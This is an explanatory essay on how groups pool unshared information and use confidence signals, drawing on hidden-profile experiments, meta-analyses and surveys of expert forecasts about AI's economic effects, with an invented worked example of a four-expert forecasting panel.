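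*‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments by Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt on what happens when people learn each other's preferences. Among participants given invented information about their colleagues' preferences, 28% solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those given none. Participants did worse with this information even when one of the invented colleagues favoured the right answer. In face-to-face groups, 40% found the best option when they had to exchange facts before preferences, but only 7% did when preferences came first.

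Time spent on shared facts may do little harm. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups discussed more shared than unshared information, as groups usually do, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed and on what members had preferred beforehand. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise conclude that groups fail because they pool too little information, rather than because they favour shared information. The decisions of the groups they studied were better than the average of the members' first choices, unlike those of the groups in the student election.

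### What the meta-analyses add

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option under a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts. According to Nicholson and colleagues, they also found that the quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of the group's unshared facts that members mentioned, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion devoted to unshared facts. Mentioning each unshared fact at all seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

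*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, covers 72 studies and 4,795 groups, including working teams. Teams that exchanged more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was stronger for exchanging unshared information (0.50) than for talking openly in general (0.32). The overall correlation was 0.21 when researchers used objective measures of performance, such as profits, but 0.51 when they relied on somebody's opinion of the team, so part of the overall figure may reflect a tendency to think well of teams that talk. These correlations also don't show that sharing information improves performance, because careful people may both share more facts and make better decisions.

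Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also looked at when groups share information. Members shared more when they were similar to each other (0.22) and when more of them could have found the right answer alone (0.52, from four studies), so groups shared most when they had the least to gain from it. The preference for discussing shared facts was also stronger on questions without a demonstrable answer (0.86, from only four studies) than on questions with one (0.62). These results are discouraging for a panel that brings together several fields to make forecasts about AI, because its members know different things and cannot prove their answers.

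### Physicians and board members

Most of these participants were students deciding about imaginary people, and experienced professionals might do better. In the 1990s, the psychologist James Larson and his colleagues had teams of three physicians diagnose hypothetical patients. Each physician first watched a different version of a videotaped interview with the patient. Like the students, the physicians mentioned shared facts earlier and more often than unshared ones, and teams that pooled more unshared facts made more accurate diagnoses. Encouragingly, as the discussion went on, the team leaders became more likely than the others to repeat unshared facts, which keeps those facts from being dropped after a single mention.

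In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a hidden-profile task to 141 supervisory and managing board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who worked in groups of three to choose a manager from three candidates. In a pre-test, eight other board members saw all the facts, and all eight picked the best candidate. Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision picked that candidate. When at least two members of a group started out preferring the same candidate, the group chose that candidate in 29 of 35 cases.

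The board members were nevertheless quite confident in their decisions and satisfied with how they had reached them. More confident groups were not right more often, and they tended to have spent less time talking.

Experience in making decisions evidently did not protect these groups, but the test was hard. Coffeng and colleagues allowed only 15 minutes for discussion and did not tell the board members that their information differed, although Stasser and Titus had told their students this. Professional knowledge also gave no one an advantage in the task, whereas a specialist in a real meeting may know that a fact is important and that the others are unlikely to have heard it.

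### Remedies

The most thoroughly tested remedy is real disagreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked students which pilot they preferred and assigned them to groups based on their answers.

| Members' situation before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
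| Disagreed, and one member was right | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, though the rise from 7% to 26% only just reached statistical significance. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. Groups with disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups without it, and mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. They therefore said more about the best candidate, which accounted statistically for their better decisions. The 62% is harder to interpret because the students who preferred the best candidate had seen the same kind of misleading facts as everyone else, so they may have been better judges to begin with.

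Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in the student election, but they had only tried to create it through the facts they handed out, and members' actual preferences often differed from what they intended. The board members are a more troubling exception. In seven of their groups, each member preferred a different candidate, so one member must have preferred the best one, yet none of these groups chose it. If such groups normally succeed 62% of the time, all seven would fail by chance about once in 900 times. The time limit may be the reason, since disagreement helped the students largely by making them talk longer than the board members could.

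Staged disagreement has a weaker record. Greitemeyer and colleagues told each member to argue for a different candidate, and the groups mentioned more facts that only one member held but made no better decisions. Coffeng and colleagues had some groups use either this procedure or a form for marking each candidate's strengths and weaknesses. Of these groups, 14% chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups that used neither. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the groups that used the procedure or the form felt they had weighed the pros and cons better. In another experiment, groups with a devil's advocate, assigned to argue against the emerging decision, made better decisions, but their members reported more personal friction.

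Nicholson and colleagues list two other measures that improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum made sure everyone knew which member had expertise in what. This probably helps because members then know whom to ask, and because a fact from a recognised expert needs less confirmation from others. Andrea Hollingshead had groups rank all the options instead of choosing one, which requires them to discuss every option, including those nobody supports. Nicholson and colleagues' own method, which asks groups to imagine that their decision has turned out badly and explain why, also helped in a hiring task.

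The evidence on written records is mixed. Faulmüller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read a transcript of a discussion were more likely to solve the hidden profile if they listed and organised the facts as they read. The board members' form did not help, perhaps because they had to fill it in from memory. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024), groups of three to six people could bring their own notes to the discussion, and 23 of 44 groups (about 52%) chose the best candidate for a university post. That is high for a hidden profile, for which Coffeng and colleagues quote a usual range of zero to 30%. But the study had no comparison groups without notes, and other features of the task may have made it easier.

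*How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) holds that groups have to first discuss and then process information intensively and without bias. The remedies fit this account. Assigned roles can bring out more facts, but they don't make people give those facts proper weight.

### Members with their own aims

In 2004 Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Isabel Botero objected that hidden-profile research treats people as cooperative partners who merely forget to mention things. In real organisations, members choose what to reveal. A manager may keep quiet about a fact that would hurt her department, or announce one that nobody else knows in order to look well informed. The sampling model leaves out such motives, which could reduce or increase the number of unshared facts that members mention.

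The usual reply is that laboratory experiments isolate a failure that occurs even when everyone wants the right answer. The students choosing a pilot could win a prize only if their group chose correctly, and they had no reason to hide anything. Conflicting interests would then usually make the problem worse. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera found that competing group members were more reluctant than cooperating ones to give up their first preferences.

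The reply is a better defense of the experiments as evidence of a problem than as a guide to solving it. Telling everyone who the expert is will work if she is willing to answer questions, but not if she has promised her employer to keep the relevant facts secret or expects that answering would make her lose the argument.

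## A worked case: four fields with different facts about AI

Hidden-profile experiments usually ask groups to choose between candidates, but unshared facts can mislead a panel that estimates a probability too. Everything in the following example is invented. A machine-learning researcher, an economist, a specialist in chip supply and a lawyer each estimate the probability that AI will do most remote office work by 2035. All four start from even odds, and all have seen the same public evidence, such as test scores and product launches, which points towards yes. Each also knows one fact that the others don't, and these four facts all point towards no:

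- The researcher knows that AI agents which handle week-long projects well tend to fail on projects lasting months.
- The economist knows that most firms with AI tools have kept their old staffing and procedures.
- The chip specialist knows that the factories for a key component will open three years late.
- The lawyer knows that insurers are about to require a named person to check all AI-generated work.

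### Adding up the evidence

Log-odds let us combine evidence by adding. If the answer to a question is yes with probability p, the odds of yes are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. By Bayes' rule, a new fact multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely we would be to see it if the answer were yes to how likely if it were no, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds.

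In the example, the public evidence adds 1.5, because it is about 4.5 times as likely to appear if the answer is yes. Each of the four separate facts subtracts 0.8, because it is about 2.2 times as likely to appear if the answer is no. The table shows what a member should believe after learning some or all of these four facts.

| Separate facts the member knows | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
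| None | 1.5 | 82% |
| Their own | 0.7 | 67% |
| Their own and one colleague's | −0.1 | 48% |
| Their own and two colleagues' | −0.9 | 29% |
| All four | −1.7 | 15% |

Working alone, all four experts say 67%, so their average is also 67%. Someone who knew all the facts would say 15%. The organiser sees four experts from different fields agree exactly and may take this as a reason for confidence. The experts may feel they have been careful, since each has already gone below the 82% that the public evidence supports.

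The same failure can cause a panel to miss fast progress. Suppose the public evidence subtracts 1.5 and each separate fact adds 0.8. For instance, the researcher might have seen a much better unreleased model, and the chip specialist might know that new factories will open early. Each member now estimates 33%, so the average is also 33%, but the pooled facts support 85%.

### Why the average goes wrong

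When we average the four log-odds, the public evidence keeps its full weight of 1.5 because it appears in all four estimates. Each separate fact appears in only one, so averaging shrinks it from −0.8 to −0.2. The result is 1.5 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.7, which is 67% again.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) shows, with two experts estimating a quantity, that an average gives their shared information the right weight and their private information too little. So this kind of failure doesn't come from counting shared information too many times, as people sometimes say. In another of the paper's examples, one doctor has seen only a patient's scan and another only a blood test, and each puts the probability that the patient is healthy at 90%. Any kind of mean is then 90%, but someone who had seen both results would be more confident. If the odds were even beforehand and the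 tests are independent, the right figure is about 99%.

No formula that uses only the four estimates can solve the problem. If four people all say 67% because they have read exactly the same evidence, the pooled answer should be 67%. If they have no public evidence and each has one separate fact worth +0.7, it should be 94%. In the main example, the pooled answer is 15%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) makes the general point that the best combination is not well defined without assumptions about how the forecasters' information overlaps. Extremizing formulas, which push an average further from 50%, would help the panel that should say 94% and harm the one that should say 15%.

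Adding log-odds also requires the facts to be independent once we fix the answer. Among possible futures in which AI does most remote office work, learning one fact must not make another more or less likely, and the same must hold among futures in which it doesn't. The economist's and lawyer's facts could easily be dependent, since firms may be keeping their old procedures because they expect the insurers' requirement. If the two facts are really one, the panel has three separate facts and the answer is 29%. Obstacles can also make each other less important. A three-year delay in chip supply matters little if firms would need ten years to reorganise anyway. So 15% is the lowest estimate that pooling four facts of this strength could justify, unless some of them reinforce each other.

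### What economists and AI experts expect

Real experts may have less separate knowledge than these four. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (generalists selected for a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents an average of about eight hours. Respondents answered without group discussion, so the results describe nominal groups.

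Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents also forecast US GDP growth, both overall and under each scenario. The table groups company employees and policy researchers together as AI experts, as Karger and colleagues usually do. The probabilities are averages, and the growth rates are median forecasts of annual growth over five years.

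| Group | Probability of rapid progress | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | Growth to 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The groups nearly agree about 2030 and differ more about 2050. Forecasts vary more within groups than between them. For example, the middle half of AI experts gave the slow scenario probabilities from 16.5% to 60%.

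The groups' written reasons were also broadly similar. Economists mentioned slow adoption, politics and an ageing population, but also shortages of chips and energy. A chip specialist who joined them would not be the first to raise supply problems, though the economists probably wouldn't know when a particular factory will open. This overlap suggests that four facts worth 0.8 each may exaggerate what real fields can add. The agreement between the groups is weaker evidence for this, because the four invented experts agree perfectly despite having different facts. The survey also showed everyone the same historical data, and Karger and colleagues suspect that people may have stayed too close to it.

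A second panel, which included 51 computer scientists, answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist gave rapid progress a probability of 20%, and the median computer scientist gave it 15%. But if progress was rapid, the median economist expected growth of 3.0% to 2030, while the median computer scientist expected 5.0%. The two fields differed mainly about what rapid progress would do to the economy.

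The main survey found the same kind of disagreement within fields. Karger and colleagues divided the total variance in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
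| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists therefore disagreed far more about AI's economic effects than about its progress. The same was true of AI experts, whose disagreement about effects accounted for 14.3% of the variance, compared with 0.5% for progress. Most of the variance, though, came from people being unsure of their own forecasts.

The figure for progress is probably too low. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of those two will happen as disagreement about effects. This is unlikely to overturn the result, because economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. Karger and colleagues add that two people could imagine quite different systems when reading the rapid scenario, though the written reasons suggest most people understood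 it similarly.

The survey may also have missed people with the most extreme expectations. In a model from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 if AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. This scenario specifies how much work AI systems do, whereas Karger's rapid scenario specifies what they can do. Much of the gap between 15% and the economists' 3.3% may therefore reflect how quickly firms would put capable systems to work. An economist and a lawyer may know more about that than a machine-learning researcher.

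### Which premises divide opinions about AI risk

Long interviews give people more room to explain their reasoning than surveys, which record forecasts and sometimes short explanations. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse Lex Fridman podcast interviews released between 2018 and March 2026. Two models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and a third reconciled the results. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and value judgments.

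The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They counted a contradiction as a root disagreement if it would remain after the others were settled. The table compares each type's share of all premises with its share of root disagreements. It leaves out definitions, which played a small part in both debates.

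| Type of premise | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Causal beliefs | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether well-behaved systems could stop dangerous ones. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in a third debate, about AI and human relationships, but the sample was too small to be sure.

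Pooling facts could achieve more than the low share for current facts suggests, because the method counts only contradictions. It misses facts that one person knows and another has never heard of. If the models analysed interviews with the four invented experts, they would find no factual disagreement. A disagreement that they classify as being about a forecast could also rest on facts that only one side knows.

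There are other reasons for caution. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the models identified and classified disagreements. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the guest left unstated and the models filled in. The guests were not a random sample of experts. Some of the paired interviews may also be years apart, so the two speakers could have been describing different generations of AI.

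### How far the analogy with the laboratory holds

A real panel has an advantage over most laboratory groups because its members know each other's specialities, but the researcher still has to think to ask the lawyer whether the law will slow adoption. If each of the four unshared facts independently had a 55% chance of being mentioned, the rate in the pilot-selection groups, all four would come up in only about 9% of meetings.

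A published fact is not necessarily a shared one, either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that memory-chip prices have climbed. A machine-learning researcher may not have read it, even though it is public.

Jargon hinders understanding even when people do speak up. The researcher may use "adoption" to mean the number of people with an account, while the economist uses it to mean the share of working hours in which people use AI. Speakers in the podcast interviews did not state about 40% of the definitions they relied on, so colleagues may not notice such a difference.

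Suppose the researcher works for an AI company and must keep her fact secret, but the other three reveal theirs. She reaches 15%, her colleagues reach 29%, and the average is about 25%. That is still much closer to 15% than 67% was, so the exchange still helps when one member withholds a fact. She could also tell the others how far her secret fact moves her estimate, but they would have to trust her.

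A different difficulty arises when panelists use different methods, because a fact they all know may affect only some of their estimates. The researcher may extend a trend in AI capabilities, while the economist asks how long earlier technologies took to spread. A delay in chip supply changes the researcher's trend, but the economist may ignore it because she thinks her historical average already includes similar delays.

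Also, no one can demonstrate that a fact is worth 0.8. Suppose all four experts share everything, but each gives colleagues' facts half the weight they deserve, perhaps because they can't check them. Each then arrives at log-odds of 1.5 − 0.8 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.5, or a probability of 38%. Sharing everything has moved the panel from 67% to 38%, but it would reach 15% only if the experts trusted each other's facts enough to give them full weight.

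### Unshared facts and different starting points

The four experts all started from even odds, which real experts rarely do. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, the researcher thinks the probability is 80% and the economist thinks it is 20%. These starting points are called priors. They agree on how much each piece of evidence should shift the odds.

| | Researcher | Economist |
|---|---|---|
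| Prior | 80% | 20% |
| After the public evidence | 95% | 53% |
| After adding their own fact | 89% | 33% |
| After hearing all four facts | 42% | 4% |

Pooling the facts lowers both estimates but does not remove the disagreement, since the researcher's odds are 16 times the economist's in every row. The gap in their estimates shrinks from 56 to 38 percentage points between the last two rows only because both estimates move to a part of the scale where the same odds ratio spans fewer percentage points. An observer could mistake the smaller gap for partial agreement.

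Economists provide a real example of disagreement that comes from different assumptions rather than hidden facts. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both put their own assumptions into the same formula to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu's estimate is about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, while Aghion and Bunel's is between 0.5 and 1.3. Each side can read the other's paper, so a meeting to exchange facts would probably not bring their estimates closer.

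In practice, different priors are harder to separate from unshared knowledge. An economist's prior may sum up hundreds of cases that she could not list in an afternoon, so part of what looks like a different starting point may be knowledge she hasn't shared. Pooling facts also doesn't settle disagreement about how much weight each fact deserves, even between people with the same prior. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which opposing experts on AI risk worked through their disagreements for months and still converged very little. Either different assumptions or distrust of each other's evidence could explain this.

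An organiser could begin to separate the two causes by asking each panellist for two estimates, one based only on a common briefing and one that also uses everything else they know. Karger and colleagues asked for overall forecasts, which combine the effects of both causes. In the last example, the panellists' first estimates would be 95% and 53%, which reveals the difference in their priors. Their second estimates would be 89% and 33%, a fall of 0.8 in log-odds for each panellist. This fall shows that each panellist knows something discouraging that is not in the briefing, and the organiser can then ask what it is.

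## Studies of confidence as a signal in groups

Panellists who cannot check each other's facts can still notice how sure their colleagues seem. Deferring to the most confident speaker is sensible only if confidence goes with accuracy. Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from experiments on eyesight, because researchers can measure how well each person sees.

### Two people looking for a faint target

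Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two displays in quick succession. Each display lasted 85 milliseconds and contained six striped patches arranged in a circle. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person privately chose the display they thought contained it. If the partners disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then they learned which answer was right.

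A person's sensitivity measures how quickly their answers become reliable as the contrast difference grows. Someone with twice the sensitivity does equally well with half the difference. Bahrami and colleagues compared four theories of what partners communicate, each of which predicts the pair's joint sensitivity from the individual sensitivities s₁ and s₂. The last three columns show the predicted joint sensitivity when one partner has a sensitivity of 1 and the other is equally good, somewhat worse or much worse.

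| What the partners use | Joint sensitivity | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.6 | 1 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin flip if they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Choices, plus feedback on who is better | The larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| What each saw and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.17 | 1.02 |

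The confidence formula follows from a simple model. Each person's impression is the true contrast difference plus random noise, and their confidence is that impression divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Everyone's confidence therefore has a noise variance of 1, but a more sensitive person's confidence contains more signal. If the pair adds the two confidences, counting those for the second display as positive and those for the first as negative, the signals sum to an amount proportional to s₁ + s₂. The variances sum to 2, so the noise grows by a factor of √2.

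The pair therefore beats its better member only if (s₁ + s₂)/√2 exceeds s₁, where s₁ is the larger sensitivity. This requires s₂/s₁ to exceed √2 − 1, or about 41%. Below that, the weaker partner adds more noise than signal. Partners who could report separately what they saw and how well they see would never lose by cooperating, since they could discount the weaker one's impressions, but a confidence report merges the two pieces of information.

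The results fit the confidence formula. In 15 pairs with similar eyesight, joint answers were better than the better partner's. When Bahrami and colleagues secretly added noise to one partner's display, the benefit disappeared, and most pairs in which the weaker partner had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity did worse than the better partner alone. Pairs who could share only their choices did not beat their better partner, even with feedback after every trial.

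Pairs who could talk but never learned the right answers still benefited. This is encouraging for questions without feedback, but people have spent their lives judging how clearly they see things and have no comparable practice in judging what the world will be like in 2040.

### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, produced the same benefit without conversation. He had 38 people do the visual task alone, then paired them and took the more confident partner's answer on each trial. He first rescaled the confidence ratings so that habitually confident people would not win every disagreement. The selected answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partner in each pair. Taking the most confident of three people's answers raised the figure to 71.9%. Koriat adds in his supplement that the benefit was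 larger when partners' choices were more independent.

He then asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and included many pairs that most people get wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Answer used | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better partner's | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| More confident partner's | 85.9% | 19.9% |
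| Less confident partner's | 79.2% | 31.9% |

The same is true of general-knowledge questions. When two people disagree, the more confident one is probably right about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but probably wrong about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Koriat's explanation is that people draw on a largely shared pool of clues and feel confident when the clues they happen to recall agree. Suppose each person recalls three clues at random from a large pool and gives the answer that most of those clues favour. They feel sure if all three clues agree and unsure if the clues split two to one. The table shows how often they are right for different proportions of good clues in the pool. The last row shows how often the more confident of two people's answers is right, with a coin flip if they disagree and are equally confident.

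| Probability of being right | 70% of clues favour the right answer | 30% of clues favour the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 78% | 22% |
| One person who feels sure | 93% | 7% |
| One person who feels unsure | 70% | 30% |
| The more confident of two | 84% | 16% |

The group members in the right-hand column are sincerely confident because their clues agree, and they cannot tell that the pool of clues is misleading. Following the most confident member can therefore reduce random error, but it makes a shared bias worse.

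*When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) found the same pattern in real conversations, in two experiments with 40 pairs each. The first used pairs of irregular lines, and the second used true-or-false geography questions, such as whether Lima is west of Miami (it is east). When partners disagreed, they chose the more confident partner's answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 65% in the second, so confidence influenced their choice but did not fully determine it. Talking made pairs more accurate on items that most people got right and less accurate on the others, with no significant benefit overall. In the first experiment, when pairs agreed on a wrong answer to a misleading item, their average confidence rose from 72% before they talked to 80% afterwards.

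These pairs could argue for as long as they liked, yet communication still strengthened the majority view, as Becker, Guilbeault and Smith had also found. So being able to exchange reasons is probably not enough to explain why Burdea and Woon found the opposite.

The psychologist Emmanuel Trouche and his colleagues objected in 2014 that, on reasoning problems, good arguments matter more than confidence. In their experiments, groups tended to adopt the correct answer if any member had it, even when that member was less confident than the others. Koriat accepts that this can happen when an answer is demonstrable, but the answers to his own questions about wavy lines and geography were not.

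Conversation may also add something that confidence ratings don't capture. *Does interaction matter?* tested whether choosing the more confident answer could replace interaction in a visual task, and Koriat notes that pairs who interacted did better than this rule predicted. But that study did not separate misleading items from ordinary ones. An organiser would need to know whether the panel's question is misleading. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, quoted by the British Psychological Society, asks whether any cues could reveal this in advance.

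### Weighting votes by confidence

Two moderately confident people can reasonably overrule one who is more confident. Confidence-weighted majority voting allows this by weighting each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three students judging a suspect. One is 76% sure that he is innocent, and the other two are each 51% sure that he is guilty. A simple majority vote convicts him. In the weighted vote, the vote for innocence has a weight of 1.15 and each vote for guilt has a weight of 0.04, so the group acquits him with 75% confidence. If the first student were 70% sure and the other two were each 62% sure, the votes for guilt would total 0.98 against 0.85 for innocence, and the group would convict him.

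To see whether real groups do something similar, Meyen and colleagues showed seven groups of three students a rapid series of red and blue discs. The colours came from either a fair coin or one that produced red 60% of the time, and the students had to say which. Each student saw a different series from the same coin, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and then discussed it with the other two. The groups were about as accurate as the weighted formula and more accurate than a simple majority vote. They weighted their members' votes somewhat more equally than the formula does and were less confident in their decisions.

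The formula is optimal only if members are well calibrated and their evidence is independent. Meyen and colleagues ensured independence by giving each student a separate series. The four invented experts on office work all rely on the same public evidence, so the formula would count it four times and move their panel further from the answer their pooled facts support.

### Treating unequal partners as equals

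People may also fail to defer when they should. Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) gave pairs in Denmark, Iran and China a visual task like the one Bahrami used. Two men answered separately in each of 256 trials, and if they disagreed, one saw the other's answer and made the final decision (Pacific Standard, *There's a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight*). Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reports that people took a more competent partner's choice only about half the time. Mahmoodi and colleagues call this equality bias, and it persisted even when they told participants how well each partner was doing.

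Giving every member's opinion equal weight does no harm when members are equally able, but it does more harm the more their abilities differ. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) suggests that people may weight opinions equally to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a difficult decision. The review also describes confidence matching, in which members adjust how confident they sound to match each other. This hides differences in ability that the group needs to know about. By contrast, *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) reports that pairs who came to share a vocabulary for expressing confidence improved more by working together.

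In experiments on numerical estimates, Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011, *Two to Tango*) found that people gave too little weight to their partners' estimates, especially those far from their own. For the weaker partner, this is the same mistake as equality bias, because treating a better colleague as an equal also gives that colleague's estimate too little weight. The stronger partner may give the other's estimate too little weight or, through equality bias, too much, and neither tendency is based on who knows more.

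### When a team's confident members know more

Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) tested directly whether deferring to confident people explains when discussion helps. They recorded 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams, on topics such as geographical distances, historical dates and stock prices. Two of the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that people first entered an estimate and a confidence rating, talked for two or three minutes, and then entered a second estimate without having to agree. The researchers compared the average of each team's first estimates with the average of its second.

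They also calculated each team's collective calibration before discussion, which is the extent to which its more accurate members were also more confident. Unlike ordinary calibration, this depends only on how the members rank. Suppose four people's estimates of a date miss by 5, 10, 20 and 40 years, and they say they are 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% sure of being within a year. All four are badly overconfident, but the team is collectively well calibrated because the members with smaller errors are more confident. If the person who missed by 40 years were the most confident, the team could easily follow the wrong member.

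Silver and colleagues found that collectively calibrated teams were more likely to improve, even after controlling for how much the members knew. They argue that groups usually listen to their most confident members, so if the more accurate members are also more confident before the discussion, they have more influence during it. Teams that could identify their most knowledgeable member also did better.

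Overall, teams' average estimates improved only about 55% to 60% of the time, much as in the chatroom experiments of Becker and colleagues, but their confidence rose about 90% of the time. People nearly always expected discussion to help, and afterwards they believed it had. A panel's feeling that a meeting was useful is therefore poor evidence that its estimate has improved.

Silver and colleagues measured collective calibration but did not assign it, so something else may explain part of its link to the effect of discussion. Some of their questions may have misled most people, as a question about the capital of Australia does. Such a question, not the team members, would cause both the poor collective calibration and the harm from discussion. Hiring self-aware members, which Silver tentatively suggests, would not help much in that case.

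### How listeners judge a confident speaker

People tend to assume that a more confident adviser knows more, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers in three experiments. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers were right equally often about whether each of 24 stocks would rise. Two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident one, and most thought he knew more.

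Listeners' preference for confident speakers can reverse when they learn about a mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that an error hurt the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of witnesses who had expressed doubt, and the less confident witness could then seem more credible. Overconfidence therefore puts a speaker's credibility at risk only if somebody finds the mistake and remembers how sure the speaker was.

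Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2012) found that people who overrated their own abilities gained status in their groups because they talked more and sounded more assured, which others took as a sign of competence. In 2019 Tenney, Anderson and others compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed through manner. Both impressed people at first. Once people saw how the speakers had performed, they thought less of those who had made overconfident claims than of cautious speakers, but they still preferred those who had only looked and sounded confident to the cautious ones. Colleagues can't check a tone of voice against the outcome as they can a statement such as "I'm 95% sure".

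People can also end up following whoever answers first. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* (2025), the partner who needed less evidence before deciding tended to answer first. That partner then led the pair and limited its accuracy, however well the other could see. A panellist who answers quickly and fluently may have a similar effect on colleagues who are still thinking.

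*Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams* (Rennie, Prieur and Platt, 2023) also links how much people talk to who is seen as the leader. Sixteen members of a student club worked on hidden profiles in groups of four over 16 video sessions. Afterwards, each participant named the person they considered the group's leader. Share of speaking time predicted this choice better than anything else the researchers measured, including rank in the club.

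In these sessions, following the main talkers may have done no harm. Ten of the 16 groups found the right answer, and speaking time was more unequal in those groups than in the others. The people others saw as leaders also talked more about the correct option than the club's officers did. But the sample was very small and came from one club, and Becker and colleagues found almost no correlation between talkativeness and accuracy in their much larger chatroom experiments.

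*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. When advisers made several predictions, people also took variation in the advisers' confidence as a sign of expertise. This is reasonable, since someone who is 90% sure of everything probably isn't distinguishing between easy and hard questions.

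### Confidence on a panel from several fields

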